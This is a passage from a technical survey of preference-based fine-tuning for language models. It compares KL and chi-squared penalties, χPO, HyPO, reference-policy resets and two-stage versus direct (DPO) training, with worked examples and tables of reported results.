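In DPO, $\beta$ controls movement less directly. Near the start of training, the DPO loss contains a term proportional to the average squared gap in log ratios between the two responses in a pair. Nguyen and colleagues point out that reducing this term also reduces KL divergence if the responses come from the current policy. But the stored responses come from the reference policy, so the term becomes a poor substitute for a KL penalty as the current policy moves away from the reference policy. Measuring KL divergence on fresh samples, as Song and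 colleagues did, avoids this problem but requires generating those samples.

Training statistics don't show when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues found that, within any one model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy had a useful relationship with win rate. A team therefore needs to judge actual responses. Because the peak is broad, the team can start with a few values of $\beta$ spaced by factors of two or three, save several checkpoints from each run, and have people compare the checkpoints' responses. For direct methods, the first checkpoint should come well before the end of the first pass through the data.

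### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million, and a new policy gives it half the time, with the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. The KL divergence is

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{10^{-6}} + \tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{1-10^{-6}} \approx 6.56 - 0.35 = 6.2,$$

whereas the coverage coefficient, the average probability ratio over the policy's own responses, is

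$$\frac{0.5^2}{10^{-6}} + \frac{0.5^2}{1-10^{-6}} \approx 250{,}000.$$

Best-of-1,000 sampling has a similar KL divergence, 5.9, but a coefficient of only about 500. A KL limit of 6.5 nats would allow both policies, although the reward model's accuracy on the data is much weaker evidence about the policy that favors the rare response. Making that response a thousand times rarer would add only 3.5 nats to the KL divergence but would multiply the coefficient by a thousand.

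The same weakness appears in the penalised objective. With $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty for moving half the probability to the one-in-a-million response is only 0.31 points of reward. A reward model that overrates the response by one point would more than offset this penalty.

### Penalising the probability ratio itself

The chi-squared divergence is a direct function of the coverage coefficient:

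$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right] = \frac{C(\pi)-1}{2}.$$

For the move in the example above, a chi-squared penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ costs about 6,250 points instead of 0.31.

This penalty works because it grows faster than the reward error it guards against. Let $\hat\pi$ maximise the learned reward minus $\beta D_{\chi^2}$, and let $\eta$ again be the reward model's root-mean-square error on pairs like those in the data. The earlier coverage argument then gives

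$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{C(\pi^*)}\,\eta + \frac{\beta}{2}C(\pi^*) + \left[\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}\,\eta - \frac{\beta}{2}C(\hat\pi)\right].$$

Only the bracket depends on the learned policy. Its first term grows with $\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}$ and its second with $C(\hat\pi)$, so the bracket cannot exceed $\eta^2/(2\beta)$. A KL penalty may grow only with the logarithm of $C(\hat\pi)$, which is too slow to cancel the first term.

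Setting $\beta = \eta/\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$ minimises the bound and gives a regret of at most $2\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}\,\eta$. The result depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. Because $\eta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, $\beta$ should too, so a team with four times as many labels should halve $\beta$. In practice $C(\pi^*)$ is unknown, but setting $\beta = \eta$ still gives a weaker guarantee. If $C(\pi^*) = 100$, the bound rises from $20\eta$ to about $60\eta$.

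Huang and colleagues turn this idea into a direct method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO). DPO relies on a formula that expresses the reward in terms of the optimal policy. For a penalty of the form $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(z)]$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(z) + c(x).$$

KL divergence has $f(z) = z\log z$, which leads to the log ratio in DPO. The chi-squared divergence has $f'(z) = z-1$, which causes a difficulty. If a response's reward is low enough, the formula requires a negative probability, so the optimal policy gives the response zero probability and the formula no longer holds. Huang and colleagues therefore add the two penalties. The term $\log z$ can be as negative as necessary while $z$ remains positive, so every reward has a matching policy. Apart from constants, the combined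 formula replaces $\log z$ with

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

χPO replaces the logarithm in both log ratios of the DPO loss with $\phi$ and clips the difference between the two resulting terms to at most twice the largest possible reward in absolute value.

The new function limits how much more probable any response can become. Let rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Probability ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so at least one response to each prompt has $z \le 1$ and $\phi(z) \le 1$. Any other response's reward is at most $R$ higher, so its $\phi(z)$ is at most $1 + R/\beta$. If its $z$ is above 1, then $\log z$ is positive, which leaves

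$$z \le 1 + \frac{R}{\beta}.$$

Under a KL penalty alone, the limit is $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limits are 11 and about 22,000.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, χPO has regret of order $\sqrt{C(\pi^*)/n}$. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the compared responses are drawn from the reference policy, and that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the combined penalty. They also prove that, without the Bradley–Terry assumption, no method can always achieve a guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

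They also compared χPO with DPO by training a 1-billion-parameter model on summarisation, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates are averages over the final checkpoints of three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

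At the usual setting for DPO, one pass with $\beta = 0.05$, the methods perform about equally well. χPO mainly helps by making tuning mistakes less harmful. It still gets worse with long training, falling to 48.0%.

### A worked example with the wrong reward

Huang and colleagues' four-response problem, from the discussion of coverage, shows what the penalties do when the reward model is wrong. With $n = 10$, the reference policy gives a decent response 50% of the time, a common worthless one 40% of the time, and two rare responses, one excellent and one worthless, 5% of the time each. Suppose the data contain neither rare response and the fitted reward model swaps their rewards.

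With a KL penalty and $\beta = 0.2$, each response's weight is its reference probability times $e^{\hat r/0.2}$:

- decent: $0.5 \times e^{2.5} = 6.09$
- rare and worthless: $0.05 \times e^{5} = 7.42$
- rare and excellent: $0.05 \times e^0 = 0.05$
- common and worthless: $0.4 \times e^0 = 0.40$

Dividing by the total, 13.96, gives the probabilities.

With the combined penalty, each ratio solves $z + \log z = (\hat r - c)/0.2$, where $c = 0.155$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The right-hand side is 1.72 for the decent response, 4.22 for the overrated one and −0.78 for each of the other two, which gives ratios of 1.39, 3.09 and 0.33.

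| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference policy | KL penalty | Combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 43.6% | 69.6% |
| Rare and excellent | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Rare and worthless | 0 | 1 | 5% | 53.1% | 15.5% |
| Common and worthless | 0 | 0 | 40% | 2.9% | 13.2% |
| **Average true reward** | | | **0.30** | **0.22** | **0.36** |

Training with the KL penalty makes the policy worse than the reference policy, while training with the combined penalty makes it better. The results differ partly because the combined penalty is stronger at the same $\beta$. But even with the best $\beta$ for each penalty, the policy scores 0.34 with the KL penalty and 0.37 with the combined penalty.

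If the fitted reward happened to be correct, the KL policy would earn 0.75 with $\beta = 0.2$, while the more cautious combined penalty would earn only 0.50. If the fitted reward were equally likely to be correct or wrong, the KL policy would do slightly better on average, at 0.49 against 0.43. The chi-squared guarantee protects against the case where the fitted reward is wrong, but does not ensure a higher average. That protection is more useful for real text than in this symmetric example, because a strange response that a reward model rates highly is more likely to be bad than excellent.

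A team could try to protect itself with a larger $\beta$ in the KL penalty. For general $n$, the rare worthless response overtakes the decent one when $\beta$ falls below $1/(2\log n)$. Huang and colleagues show why a large $\beta$ is also harmful by adding a second prompt, on which the decent response is only slightly better than the rest. When $\beta$ is large, that small advantage has little effect on the policy.

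More data therefore helps little under the KL penalty. The following figures use the best $\beta$ for each penalty and the least favourable advantage on the second prompt for that $\beta$. With 1,000 comparisons, the policy falls short of always giving the decent response by 0.034 under the KL penalty and 0.008 under the combined one. With a million comparisons, the shortfall is about 0.0095 under the KL penalty, a reduction by a factor of less than 4, and about 0.0003 under the combined one, a reduction by a factor of more than 30.

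### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Another remedy keeps the DPO loss and adds an ordinary supervised term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to the reference policy's responses:

$$\max_\pi\; \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] - \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi).$$

Apart from a constant, the extra term is $-\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, a KL penalty with its arguments reversed. The penalty becomes very large if the policy assigns almost no probability to a response that the reference policy often gives.

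The term comes from a pessimistic objective. The learner maximizes the policy's worst-case lead over the reference policy, where an adversary chooses the reward and is penalized for fitting the comparisons badly. The problem becomes easy to solve if the adversary chooses the reward first and the learner then chooses the policy. As in Fisch and colleagues' method, the policy's best lead for a given reward $r$ is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The adversary therefore picks a reward that fits the labels and keeps this divergence small, which is what DPO with a supervised loss does.

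Huang and colleagues report that Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) prove that the original objective needs only single-policy coverage, and that Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for linear rewards. But the swap is valid only if the set of candidate rewards is convex, meaning that the average of any two candidates is also a candidate. Linear rewards meet this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because representing the average of two networks' outputs may take a larger network.

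In the four-response problem, the two candidate rewards differ only in which rare response is excellent. If neither rare response appears in the data, both candidates fit the labels equally well. They also lead to the same value of the supervised term, because the two rare responses have the same reference probability. The supervised term therefore can't prevent the learner from choosing the wrong candidate, however large $\alpha$ is, and with $\beta = 0.2$ the policy still earns 0.22.

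If the average of the two rewards were also a candidate, the supervised term would favour it. Both rare responses would then have a fitted reward of 0.5, and the policy would give the decent response 79% of the time and earn 0.47. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that DPO with a supervised loss either loses a constant amount of reward or improves only at a rate of $1/\log n$ on the two-prompt version of the problem.

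The counterexample has only two candidate rewards, while those for language models are far more varied, so it doesn't prove that the supervised loss is useless for them. But the experimental evidence isn't encouraging either. In Nguyen and colleagues' summarisation test, the method still over-optimised with $\beta = 0.01$. On Anthropic's HH data, GPT-4 judged its responses better than the preferred responses in 66.5% of comparisons, versus 71.1% for DPO.

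### Resetting the reference policy

Some training recipes periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy, so the policy can keep moving even though each stage has a strong penalty. If each stage reaches its exact optimum, the effect of the reward accumulates, as Kim and colleagues found with REBEL, and $i$ stages with penalty $\beta$ are equivalent to one stage with penalty $\beta/i$. Resetting the reference policy is therefore risky when the reward is wrong. In the four-response example, a second stage with $\beta = 0.2$ would raise the probability of the overrated response from 53% to 94% and reduce the true reward from 0.22 to 0.03.

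The best theoretical argument for resets concerns optimisation. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assume that the reward is correct and study how quickly a policy-gradient method finds the best response. They construct a problem in which the starting policy gives the best response at least one time in six. During training, the average reward rises steadily, but the probability of the best response first becomes extremely low. The method then rarely samples that response, so it learns about it very slowly. Shang and colleagues described the same problem, in which the policy shifts towards a mediocre but common response and away from the best one.

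A KL penalty towards the original policy doesn't prevent this. Dropping a response with a reference probability of one in six, without changing the relative probabilities of the others, gives a KL divergence of only 0.18 nats. The penalty also has to be weak to allow a nearly optimal final policy, so it has little effect until the best response has almost disappeared. Resets let a team use a strong penalty at every stage, which prevents large losses of probability, and still reach the optimum after enough stages. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a class of simple policies with fixed features, the number of samples and steps that several such methods need depends on how often the starting policy gives the best response.

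Resets have also helped with imperfect rewards, but not consistently. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) tested them on four summarisation models trained with GRPO, a policy-gradient method related to PPO, using a separate reward model as the true judge. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and two other models gained 8 and 16 points. The fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, went from 82.5% to 82.0%. Resets made little difference to DPO.

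Weakening the penalty in a single stage did not match these gains, although the two approaches have the same theoretical optimum. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to where training settles. When they continued training after the reward had levelled off, the policy moved to a flatter region, where small changes in its parameters hardly affect the reward, and the reward model was more accurate on the policy's responses there. A team that uses resets should check true quality after each stage, because the method does not guarantee that the next stage will start from such a region.

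### How much the choice of penalty matters in practice

The proofs show that a KL penalty can fail where a chi-squared penalty succeeds. Experiments with language models show a smaller difference, and a well-tuned KL penalty is often good enough.

Ackermann and colleagues tested several options on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. They tuned each method's strength and stopped training according to win rate against reference responses, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge.

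| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty accounts for most of the improvement in the two smaller models. The gradient penalty did even better. It discourages sharp peaks in the learned reward without limiting how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could also favour a flat region where the reward is wrong. Their theory covers continuous actions, not text.

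The KL penalty helped most when the reward was easy to exploit. In another of their experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on school maths using scores from a small language model. Its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a KL penalty, but rose to 55.5% with one. When a program checked the answers instead, the penalty gave no benefit.

Evidence for the chi-squared penalty is mixed. In Nguyen and colleagues' summarisation test with $\beta = 0.01$, χPO was the only earlier method that did not over-optimise. With $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass through the data, χPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 (6.85% against 5.81%) but lower on HH (67.2% against 71.1%) and on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation (5.09 against 5.39). Their own method, which weights each pair by how probable its two responses are under the current policy relative to the reference policy, beat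 DPO on all three.

Theory and practice differ partly because the hard examples contain responses that the data give no information about. Real reward models generalise between similar responses, so a large probability ratio is often harmless. A limit on the ratio can even be too strict for long responses. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, χPO's optimal policy can make a response at most 21 times as probable as it is under the reference policy. Spread evenly over 200 tokens, that is an increase of only 1.5% per token, which leaves little room for a general change such as a more polite tone.

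The other reason is that the experiments with good KL results used a judge to tune $\beta$ or choose the stopping point, whereas the theorems concern a learner that has only the stored comparisons. A team that can do several runs and have people evaluate the checkpoints has little to gain from switching away from the KL penalty. χPO makes more sense for a team that can do only one or two runs, or that cannot test the policy before using it.

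## Training with a separate reward model or directly on the comparisons

Two-stage training fits a reward model to the comparisons, then optimises the policy against it with PPO or a similar method. Direct training uses DPO or a related method to train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The two are equivalent only under ideal conditions, and in real projects the resulting policies can differ a great deal.

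### A response the reference policy never gives

The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so a policy can fit every comparison and still behave badly elsewhere. Song and colleagues prove this with one prompt and three responses. The reference policy sometimes gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ but never $y_3$, so $y_3$ never appears in a comparison.

Suppose the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each, their true rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy gives $y_1$ 73% of the time and $y_2$ 27%. Multiplying both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, about 0.90, lowers them to 66% and 24%, and the remaining 10% goes to $y_3$.

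The DPO loss is the same for both policies because it depends only on the gap between the log ratios of $y_1$ and $y_2$, and both log ratios have fallen by 0.1. Song and colleagues also assume that training gets the level of the implicit reward nearly right, as well as the gap. The second policy still satisfies this assumption, because its implicit reward is only 0.1 too low on each response in the data. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of the same size in the implicit reward multiplies the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ by $e^{-1}$ and leaves 63% for $y_3$.

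Since the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective $J$ is $-\infty$. Song and colleagues prove the same for IPO. A real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability, so the KL divergence would be finite, but $y_3$ could still be nonsense that the policy produces 10% of the time.

The proof shows that a bad policy can fit the data, but it doesn't show that training will find one. In practice, training does move probability away from the stored responses. Tang and colleagues found that the preferred responses in their data became less likely, most clearly when training used only stored pairs. This can be harmless or even correct if the policy generalises well, as the linear example in the discussion of coverage showed.

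### Why bounded rewards help

Two-stage training avoids this failure if the learned reward is bounded. Its optimal policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}/Z$, so a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, however wrong its score, as long as the score is finite. If every score lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, the whole policy also stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference:

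$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\hat r}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\hat r}}[\hat r]}{\beta} - \log Z \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\hat r}}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]}{\beta} \;\le\; \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The first inequality is Jensen's, which implies that $\log Z$ is at least the average of $\hat r/\beta$ under the reference policy.

Song and colleagues' two theorems follow from this difference. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses, using the implicit reward in the case of DPO. Then

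$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\hat r}) = O\big(C_\kappa\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \quad \kappa = \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Here $C_{\text{all}}$ is the largest probability ratio under all-policy coverage, which DPO needs, and $C_\kappa$ is the largest under local coverage, which is enough for two-stage training. $C_\kappa$ can't exceed $C_{\text{all}}$, so the bound for two-stage training is never worse.

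Most of this separation comes from the assumption that rewards are bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that if a reward model could give $y_3$ an unlimited score, two-stage training would fail in the same way. They argue that the assumption is reasonable because practitioners routinely clip or normalise reward scores during reinforcement learning. DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, grows without bound as the reference probability approaches zero. The second theorem also assumes that the optimiser finds the exact solution, which PPO only approximates.

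The theorems show one way direct training can fail, but they give little reason to expect any particular two-stage run to succeed. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the KL limit is 40 nats, and the optimal policy could make a response up to $e^{40}$, or about $10^{17}$, times as probable as the reference does. The KL penalty fails in the previous section's four-response problem even though the rewards there are bounded too.

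### Adding fresh samples to DPO

If DPO goes wrong because nothing limits its KL divergence away from the stored pairs, a direct remedy is to add that limit. Song and colleagues do this in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs. It then samples new responses from the current policy and uses their log ratios to estimate the KL term. HyPO needs no labels for the new responses and no reward model or value network.

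Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on general chat and in the summarisation experiment described in the discussion of coverage. The summarisation figures are averages over three runs.

| Task and measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4 billion parameters: win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Summaries, 1.4 billion parameters: KL divergence | 45 | 27 |
| Summaries, 2.8 billion parameters: win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
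| Summaries, 2.8 billion parameters: KL divergence | 69 | 49 |
| Summaries: training time | 1–2 hours | 4–5 hours |
| Chat, 8 billion parameters: length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Chat, 8 billion parameters: training time | 3 hours | 18 hours |

On summarisation, HyPO and DPO differ only in the KL term, so HyPO's gain of four to six points is good evidence that the term helps. On chat, DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. The chat result is harder to interpret because HyPO also had a length penalty there.

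HyPO's win rate on summaries was still below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory doesn't explain the whole advantage of two-stage training, and suggest that a separately learned reward function may generalise better.

### Whether on-policy sampling explains the gap

Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of sampling by using the same IPO loss for offline and online training. Offline training used stored pairs. Online training sampled new pairs from the current policy and labelled them with a preference model fitted to the stored pairs. The policies had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter model served as a proxy for human judgement. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks, even though they tuned only the offline version. The difference was large for summarisation and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness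 and Chatbot Arena conversations.

They then tested whether online training did better simply because its data covered more responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy was trained on the same responses and labels as the online one, but in a different order. It did little better than a policy trained on the original pairs, except on Chatbot Arena conversations, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling didn't hurt performance, so the data don't have to come from the exact current policy.

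Better responses didn't close the gap either. When Tang and colleagues trained a model offline on pairs written by the final online policy, it ended up only slightly better than the starting model. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that improving the preferred responses consistently helps DPO. One possible reason is that the strong policy's responses were unlike those of the model being trained. Offline training worked better when the stored responses came from a policy close to the starting one.

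Policies trained online wrote better responses than policies trained offline, even though they were worse at classifying the stored pairs. The online policies picked the preferred response less than half the time, while the offline policies picked it in 60% to 70% of the pairs. The separate preference model was more accurate than either.

These results suggest that data coverage is not the whole explanation, but they fit well with Song and colleagues' point about fresh samples. Like the DPO loss, the IPO loss contains a squared gap in log ratios, which limits KL divergence reliably only when the responses come from the current policy. After shuffling, most responses come from an earlier or later policy. The order of the data may therefore matter because it keeps the responses close to those of the current policy, so that the squared term can limit KL divergence. Tang and colleagues did not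 test this directly.

### Which of the two is easier to represent

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that all of a reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the labels, and that responses sampled from the policy add none. Two-stage training can therefore lose information but never gain any. They prove that two-stage and direct training give the same solution if optimisation is exact and the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy's implicit reward. This holds for any coverage and any number of comparisons.

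The result does not contradict Song and colleagues' theorems, which bound the reward model but not DPO's implicit reward. A reward model that exactly matches DPO's implicit reward is unbounded too, so the theorems do not cover it.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation for the gap is that judging is often easier than writing. A fairly simple rule may be enough to tell a good summary from a bad one, while a policy that writes good summaries has to be much more complicated. A limited set of comparisons may then be enough to learn the rule but not the policy. Reinforcement learning turns the rule into a policy, so it only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple rule. They also give evidence that better regularisation, easier optimisation and wider training data for the reward model can't individually explain the gap, but they don't rule out that any of them contributes.

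In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out what happens when one of the models is too limited, assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Same result | Direct training at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage training at least as good | Either can be better |

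The three summaries from earlier illustrate both cases with a clear winner. Readers like the 100-word summary best, so its true reward is 1, while the 50-word and 150-word summaries have a true reward of 0. The reference policy produces the 50-word and 100-word summaries 49.5% of the time each and the 150-word summary 1% of the time, and $\beta = 0.1$.

Suppose first that the policy is too limited. Its one adjustable parameter sets the factor by which every extra 50 words multiplies a summary's probability. Nearly all informative comparisons are between the two shorter summaries, and the longer of these usually wins. Minimising the DPO loss therefore sets the factor to about 7,000, so the policy gives the 150-word summary 99% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.01. In two-stage training, a flexible reward model learns all three rewards correctly. The optimiser then finds the best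 policy of this limited kind, which has a factor of about 5.6 and an average reward of 0.77.

Suppose instead that the policy is flexible but the reward model can only score length linearly. The reward model makes the same mistake DPO made before, and optimising against it again puts 99% of the probability on the 150-word summary. DPO now learns the correct policy and gives the 100-word summary more than 99.9% of the time.

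Direct training therefore does better when the reward model is weaker than the policy. This can happen in practice because reward models are sometimes much smaller than the policies they train. Shi and colleagues mention a well-known system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. When both models are too limited in exactly the same way, the two kinds of training give the same result, and DPO on fresh, newly labelled samples can beat both.

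With limited data, two-stage training can outperform DPO even if both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, and its error is of order $k\log d/n$ after $n$ comparisons. DPO learns the reward through the policy, which can hide the sparsity, and its error is at least of order $d/n$. If 10 of 4,096 features matter, two-stage training needs about 49 times fewer comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants.

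That figure assumes a search over every possible set of 10 features, which is impractical. A standard method that penalises the size of the weights guarantees an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. This is still better than DPO's error for fewer than about 200,000 comparisons, but worse beyond that. Nobody knows how sparse the rewards of real language tasks are, so the example shows that the advantage is possible but not how large it usually is.

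*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of training for linear rewards and log-linear policies. The comparison again depends on the number of labels, $\beta$ and the number of parameters in each model. According to Shi and colleagues, Nika and colleagues also point out that the optimal policy can be more complicated than the reward that defines it.

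### How large the difference is in practice

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five preference datasets. PPO scored higher on all five, but by an average of only 0.7 points across 11 benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

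The choice of data mattered far more. The starting model scored 56.8, and the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, so some datasets made the model worse. Other studies that Pan and colleagues cite found DPO more sensitive than PPO to poor data and to data unlike the starting model's own responses.

Enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the quality of best-of-16 picks by 4.5 points, but the average score after PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from school maths, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. PPO can also use prompts that have no labelled responses. Using the maths benchmark's own training prompts with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy to 62%, compared with 46% for the starting model. Weaker reward models were less useful on prompts unlike those in their training data.

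In the most careful recent comparison, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2026) tuned PPO, GRPO and DPO on two tasks and measured each method's largest gain in learned reward within a set range of KL divergence. One task was giving safe answers to harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, with a 7-billion-parameter model. The other was summarising Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter model. They also reweighted 10,000 samples per prompt from the starting model to estimate the largest gain any policy could achieve.

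| | Safety | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible gain | 2.76 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.72 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.12 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.08 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.69 | 0.218 |

On safety, GRPO and PPO gained about a quarter more than DPO. On summarisation, GRPO gained 29% more than DPO, but PPO did no better than DPO. Monteiro Paes and colleagues left the two best PPO summarisation runs out of their main comparison because those runs were so noisy, and the next best gained only 0.187.

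These figures probably overstate the advantage of two-stage training. The score is the learned reward, which PPO and GRPO optimise and DPO never uses, so part of their lead may come from over-optimising it. DPO's best settings were also at the edge of the range tested on both tasks, which suggests that a wider search would have found better ones. DPO's gain on safety ranged from 0.51 to 1.69 across 18 settings, so a comparison with a badly tuned DPO run would greatly exaggerate the advantage of two-stage training.

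Two-stage training also has its own failures. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) found PPO highly sensitive to the reward model in a summarisation experiment. When the reward model overfitted its labels or became overconfident, the KL penalty stopped working and the policy collapsed into repeating high-scoring tokens. The KL bound predicts this because its limit of $2R'/\beta$ loosens as the scores spread out. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) kept PPO's KL divergence below 6 because refusals of harmless requests rose steeply at higher values.

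When both are well tuned and use the same labels, a two-stage method usually performs modestly better than DPO. The gap depends on the task and the optimiser, and is smaller than the gain from choosing better data. These comparisons used models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, so the gap could differ for the much larger models that leading companies now train.

### Choosing between them

The best-supported reason to start with DPO is that it takes less compute. It needs no reward model, value network or new responses, so a team can try several datasets and values of $\beta$ with the compute needed for one PPO run. Ivison and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of dataset will matter most. DPO saves the most when each new response is slow or expensive to produce. For example, *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent for long research tasks. Its developers scored a set of stored attempts, paired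 the best two with the worst two for each task, and ran DPO on about 21,000 pairs instead of having the agent work through new tasks during training.

Poor coverage is the main reason to go beyond plain DPO. If the stored responses came from the starting policy and the team wants only a moderate change, DPO is often enough. If they came from other models, or if the KL divergence on fresh samples keeps rising, the team should add a KL term as HyPO does or move to two-stage training with clipped rewards. Theory and controlled experiments both support the direction of this advice. No study gives a threshold for how much coverage is enough, and one can't be derived from the theorems because the probability ratios in real models are too large.

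Two-stage training is worthwhile only if the reward model is good on the policy's own responses. A team can check this by having people compare the DPO policy's responses with the reward model's best-of-16 picks from the starting model. If people clearly prefer the DPO policy's responses, the reward model is unlikely to produce a better policy through PPO. If they prefer the picks, PPO is worth trying, though Ivison and colleagues found that better picks often lead to only a slightly better policy. The theory behind this part of the rule is exact, but it concerns models whose limitations are known. For real networks, the evidence is a few experiments, and nobody has tested the best-of-16 check for choosing between the two kinds of training. The case for a separate reward model is strongest when the team also has many unlabelled prompts from the task it cares about, because DPO can't use them.

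## Loss function and baseline in direct methods

A team that trains directly on its comparisons still has to choose a loss function and a baseline, the policy against which the loss measures changes in probability. Researchers have published more than 20 variants of DPO, and many differ only in these two choices.

### A common form

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, write most direct methods in one form. For a preferred response $y_w$, a rejected response $y_l$ and a baseline $\mu$, the margin is

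$$z = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_l\mid x)},$$

and training minimises the average of some loss $\ell(z)$ over the stored pairs. Setting $\mu = 1$ for every response removes the baseline. Some methods also constrain the policy with a supervised loss.

| Method | Loss | Baseline $\mu$ | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-\beta z})$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | None |
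| IPO | $(z-\tau)^2$, with $\tau = 1/(2\beta)$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | None |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | $\max(\tau - z,\,0)$ | 1 | Supervised loss on the reference policy's responses |
| CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) | $\log(1+e^{-\beta z})$ | 1 | Supervised loss on the preferred responses |
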